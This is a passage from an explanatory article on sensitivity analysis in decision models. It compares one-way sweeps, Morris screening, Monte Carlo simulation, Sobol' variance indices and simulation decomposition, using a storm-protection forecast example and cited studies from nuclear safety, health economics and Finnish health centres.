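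The method takes 2k + 2 runs for k parameters. With three parameters it saves no runs, because the eight runs are a full factorial design, but ten parameters need only 22. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) applies it to a model of a serious coolant leak in a nuclear reactor. The model had 45 inputs, mostly the probabilities of component failures, so the two sweeps needed 92 runs, compared with about 35 trillion for a full factorial design.

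Interactions dominated the reactor results and changed the ranking of the inputs. A heating and ventilation failure at one pump ranked 26th when varied alone and third when its interactions were included. Faults in level control fell from second to ninth. A safety team that spent its budget according to the one-at-a-time ranking would have neglected the pump.

The method can miss interactions if the output does not move steadily in one direction as an input changes. In the storm forecast example, suppose the second sweep starts with C, e and L all 50 per cent above their base values. Raising C to $75,000 then lowers the forecast's value by $2,500 if C is changed first and by $2,540 if it is changed last, so cost appears to have almost no interactions. But between those end points, the forecast's value falls steadily as C rises only when e and L are at their base values. When they are at their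 high values, it rises from $27,440 to $30,240 before falling to $24,900.

### Many starting points

Morris's 1991 method repeats the one-way steps from many randomly chosen starting points. From each point, the analyst changes each of the k parameters in turn by a set step and records how much the output changes, which takes k + 1 runs. The average size of a parameter's changes, ignoring sign, measures its importance. A wide spread among the changes means the parameter's effect depends on its own starting level or on the other parameters.

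For the storm firm, raising C from $25,000 to $75,000 lowers the forecast's value at three of the four combinations of e and L and raises it at the fourth. These changes largely cancel out, so their average is $965. The average of their absolute values is $6,515, not far below the $8,435 for effectiveness.

*From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) describes a one-way analysis as a design of this type with a single starting point. An analyst can therefore improve an existing one-way analysis by repeating it from other starting points, and can later add enough points to calculate each parameter's share of the variance. Each step changes only one parameter, so the results are still easy to explain.

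Morris's method is best for deciding which of many parameters deserve closer study. A wide spread in a parameter's effects does not show which other parameters it interacts with, and ignoring the signs of the effects hides whether increasing the parameter helps or harms. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, quote a rule of thumb of 10 to 100 runs for each parameter, or 100 to 1,000 runs for a model with ten parameters.

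### Random sampling with linked inputs

Monte Carlo simulation, unlike these methods, accounts for how likely each combination of inputs is. It draws a random value for every uncertain input, runs the model, records the inputs and the result, and repeats this many times. The results show the range of possible values and how often each part of it occurs.

The firm has to decide whether to draw the inputs independently. Newman and colleagues note that analysts often do, although independence is debatable and some of the resulting combinations may be unrealistic. The table shows how much this choice matters for the storm firm if C, e and L can each take only their low or high value. C is independent of e and L in every row, and the firm uses an adapted rule.

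| How e and L vary | Average value of the forecast | Standard deviation | Chance that the forecast is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $7,393 | $7,436 | 1 in 8 |
| Both low or both high | $8,985 | $9,964 | 1 in 4 |
| One low and the other high | $5,800 | $2,500 | None |

Each of the three parameters has the same range in every row, but the standard deviation in the second row is four times that in the third. Simulating the parameters independently would therefore be misleading if they are linked.

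If the firm has records of past storms, it can preserve the links between parameters by resampling. It draws as many storms as there are in the records, allowing repeats, and averages C and A over that set. Each set gives one point on the map, and a thousand sets give a cloud of plausible points. The cloud will be wide if there are few storms, and no set will include an extreme storm unless the records do.

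The number of draws needed depends on the precision required, not on the number of parameters. With a standard deviation of $7,436, the average of 1,000 independent draws has a standard error of about $235, and 10,000 draws reduce it to about $74. More draws cannot correct a badly chosen range or an omitted dependence between inputs.

A histogram of Monte Carlo results shows how uncertain the forecast's value is but not which parameter causes the uncertainty. Kozlova and Yeomans therefore count a Monte Carlo simulation as a global sensitivity analysis only if the analyst also studies how the results depend on the inputs.

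### Shares of the variance

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of the results among the inputs. Each input has two indices. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, explain the first-order index as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the input could be fixed. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if every other input were known. In symbols, for an output Y and an input X,

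First-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

If the eight corners are equally likely, the forecast's value averages $7,393 and has a variance of about 55.3 million. The average is $6,910 when C is low and $7,875 when it is high. Each is $482.50 from the overall average, so C alone accounts for a variance of about 233,000 (the square of 482.50), or 0.4 per cent of the overall variance. To find the total index for C, the firm fixes e and L and calculates the variance that C still causes. That variance averages 17.2 million over the four combinations of e and L, or 31 per cent of the overall variance.

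The table also gives the shares for ranges of 25 per cent.

| Parameter | Alone, 50% ranges | With interactions, 50% ranges | Alone, 25% ranges | With interactions, 25% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.4% | 31% | 7% | 8% |
| e | 32% | 60% | 44% | 49% |
| L | 32% | 60% | 44% | 49% |
| All interactions together | – | 35% | – | 5% |

The totals for the three parameters add up to more than 100 per cent because each interaction counts towards every parameter involved in it.

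The shares depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Halving the ranges cuts the share due to interactions from 35 to 5 per cent, because the smaller cube barely reaches the line where the default policy changes. If insurance records fix L to within 10 per cent while C and e keep their wide ranges, the share due to L alone drops from 32 to about 1 per cent and that of e rises to 87 per cent. The model is the same in every case, so a published share means little without the ranges used to calculate it.

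Newman and colleagues applied seven methods, including Morris's and Sobol's, to models of river flow, water quality and crop growth. The methods generally ranked the inputs similarly, but the choice of input ranges was particularly critical. For the crop model, they had to narrow some ranges because certain combinations of values produced plants with unrealistic leaf areas.

Variance shares do not show which decision is right. Effectiveness alone explains 32 per cent of the variance and cost alone explains almost none, yet learning the cost could change the days on which the firm protects, while learning effectiveness alone would not.

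To analyse the decision to buy the forecast, the firm can use Monte Carlo filtering, which separates the runs in which the forecast is worth its price from the rest and compares the inputs in the two groups. At a price of $5,000 a day, the forecast is worth buying at the four of the eight corners where at least two of the three parameters are favourable (low C, high e, high L). Each parameter is favourable at three of those four corners, so cost matters as much as effectiveness or loss in determining whether the forecast is worth buying.

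Lo Piano and colleagues add that the total index does not identify which inputs interact. The firm can work this out from the eight corners, where the interaction among all three parameters accounts for 16 per cent of the variance. But a model with ten inputs has 45 possible pairs and 1,023 terms in all. Newman and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that calculating both indices for every input can take up to 1,000 × (k + 2) runs, where k is the number of inputs, or up to 12,000 runs for ten inputs. The standard calculations also require independent inputs, although Kozlova and Yeomans cite newer ones that do not.

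### What analysts do in practice

Many analysts use none of these methods. Saltelli and colleagues searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas. They reviewed 324 papers and kept 280. According to their summary, 42 per cent failed the "elementary requirement" of exploring the range of possible inputs properly.

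Other figures in the review show how much this percentage depends on judgement. In the detailed results, 34 per cent of the papers varied one input at a time, 41 per cent used global methods, and 25 per cent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. In the conclusion, the share with inadequate methods is up to 65 per cent, but it falls to just over 20 per cent if every model of unclear form is assumed to be linear. The papers reviewed were highly cited, and Saltelli and colleagues suspect that less prominent work is worse.

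Global methods are much rarer in real options research. Kozlova and Yeomans found only four papers that used them, or 3 per cent of their sample. The share for the whole field is probably lower, because their review covered only papers that gave sensitivity analysis some prominence.

Health economics has stricter guidance. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, prefers cost-effectiveness estimates from a probabilistic analysis unless the model is linear. In such an analysis, the analyst gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution and runs the model many times with values drawn from those distributions. In a nonlinear model, the average result can differ from the result at the average inputs. For the storm firm, the forecast is worth $9,400 a day at the central estimates but $7,393 on average over the eight corners. The main reason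 is that at one corner the firm would protect every day even without a forecast.

NICE regards one-way analysis as an important way to identify and explain the parameters that most affect a result, but warns that it becomes less helpful for showing combined effects as the number of parameters grows. It also advises against using break-even points for a parameter that is highly correlated with other influential ones. This applies to the storm firm's break-even cost of $144,000 if more expensive protection prevents more damage, because cost and effectiveness are then correlated.

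Some analysts reject probabilistic analysis when they have little data. *Prediction of Relapse Using Digital Technology in People in Recovery*, an economic study of an app for people recovering from addiction, argues that the method can give an impression of "spurious accuracy" when key evidence on effectiveness is missing. The study instead varied each parameter by 20 per cent and planned to do a probabilistic analysis after a clinical trial.

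The objection is reasonable, but a uniform range of 20 per cent is also a guess, and it leaves out interactions between parameters. The study's other approach is more convincing. It calculated the highest acceptable price for given levels of effectiveness, and the effectiveness needed at given prices. Like the storm firm's map, this shows where the decision changes without anyone having to estimate how likely each combination is.

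### Simulation decomposition in Finnish health centres

*Decision support framework for mitigating failure demand in healthcare* (Timonen, Kozlova and colleagues, 2026) combined Monte Carlo simulation, variance shares and a coloured chart to assess two projects intended to reduce repeat calls from patients whose problem a health centre had not resolved the first time. Such calls made up 42 per cent of all phone calls at five Finnish health centres over two weeks.

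Simulation decomposition begins with an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation and calculates each input's share of the variance in the results. The analyst picks the most influential inputs and divides the range of each into states, such as low, medium and high. Every run belongs to one combination of states. Colouring the histogram of results by combination shows which combinations produce good and bad outcomes.

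The first project would give patients clearer instructions. The number of calls for advice, the share of them that the project would prevent, and the saving per prevented call each explained about a third of the variance in the results. But the project's net present value (total savings minus costs, in today's money) was at least €144,669 in every run, so the large variance shares gave no reason to reconsider it.

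Timonen and colleagues conclude that the project would be profitable even with every input at its worst value. The simulation does not quite establish this, because random draws almost never put all the inputs at their worst values together. Running the model once with those values would settle the question.

The second project, which would text patients before a nurse called them back, lost money in more than half of the runs. The table shows its average net present value for some combinations of the two most influential inputs.

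| Saving per prevented call | Share of repeat calls prevented | Average net present value |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | −€328,821 |
| Low | High | −€157,925 |
| High | Low | −€154,248 |
| High | High | €95,307 |

Of the nine combinations of low, medium and high values for the two inputs, only high values for both give a positive average, and even then some runs lose as much as €217,553. Timonen and colleagues recommend the project only if the health centres can ensure that both inputs are high and can accept some risk.

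They describe both models as fairly simple, with linear relationships between inputs and results, but the two inputs in the second model interact noticeably. Adding their separate effects to the worst average in the table predicts €16,648 for the best combination, about €79,000 too little. Preventing more calls is worth more when each prevented call saves more money, just as effective protection is worth more when storms do more damage. In this case, the separate effects would still have identified the only profitable combination.

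The decomposition made the second project's problem easy to see, but the input ranges were estimated, mostly at plus or minus 30 per cent. Kozlova and Yeomans, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote much of the earlier work promoting the method. A comparison by independent researchers on a model with stronger interactions would be a better test of the method's advantages over simpler charts.

### When one-way sweeps are enough

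One-way sweeps are easy to explain to a manager, because when an analyst changes a single input, any change in the result must come from that input. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge this appeal and add that a model is more likely to crash or misbehave when many inputs change together. Sweeps also need few runs, since a low and a high value for each of ten parameters take 21 runs including the base case. This matters when a simulator takes hours to run. For the storm firm, sweeps save only one run, because they take seven and the corners take eight.

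Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) caution in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that local methods give insight into only one location among the possible inputs. This limitation does not matter for an additive model (one without interactions), where one-at-a-time sweeps are exact.

The storm model is additive in parts of the map if the firm varies A instead of e and L. Between the lines C = 0.13A and C = 0.60A, the forecast is worth 0.06A − 0.1C, so A and C do not interact. If the firm is sure that A lies between $180,000 and $360,000 and C between $50,000 and $75,000, every possible combination falls within this region. Raising A to $360,000 adds $7,200 to the base value of $9,400, and raising C to $75,000 subtracts $2,500. The total is $14,100, which matches the value on the map.

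One-way sweeps are also enough when only one parameter is in serious doubt. If the firm has a fixed price for protection and good records of storm damage, it can sweep effectiveness alone and find the value at which the forecast stops being worth its fee.

When the structure of a model is unknown, an analyst can check one-at-a-time sweeps by changing several parameters together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. For the storm firm, a single run with every parameter at the value most favourable to protection would reveal the interactions. A close match would be weaker evidence that there are none, because effects in opposite directions can cancel, so the analyst should test several combinations, starting with those where the decision might change.
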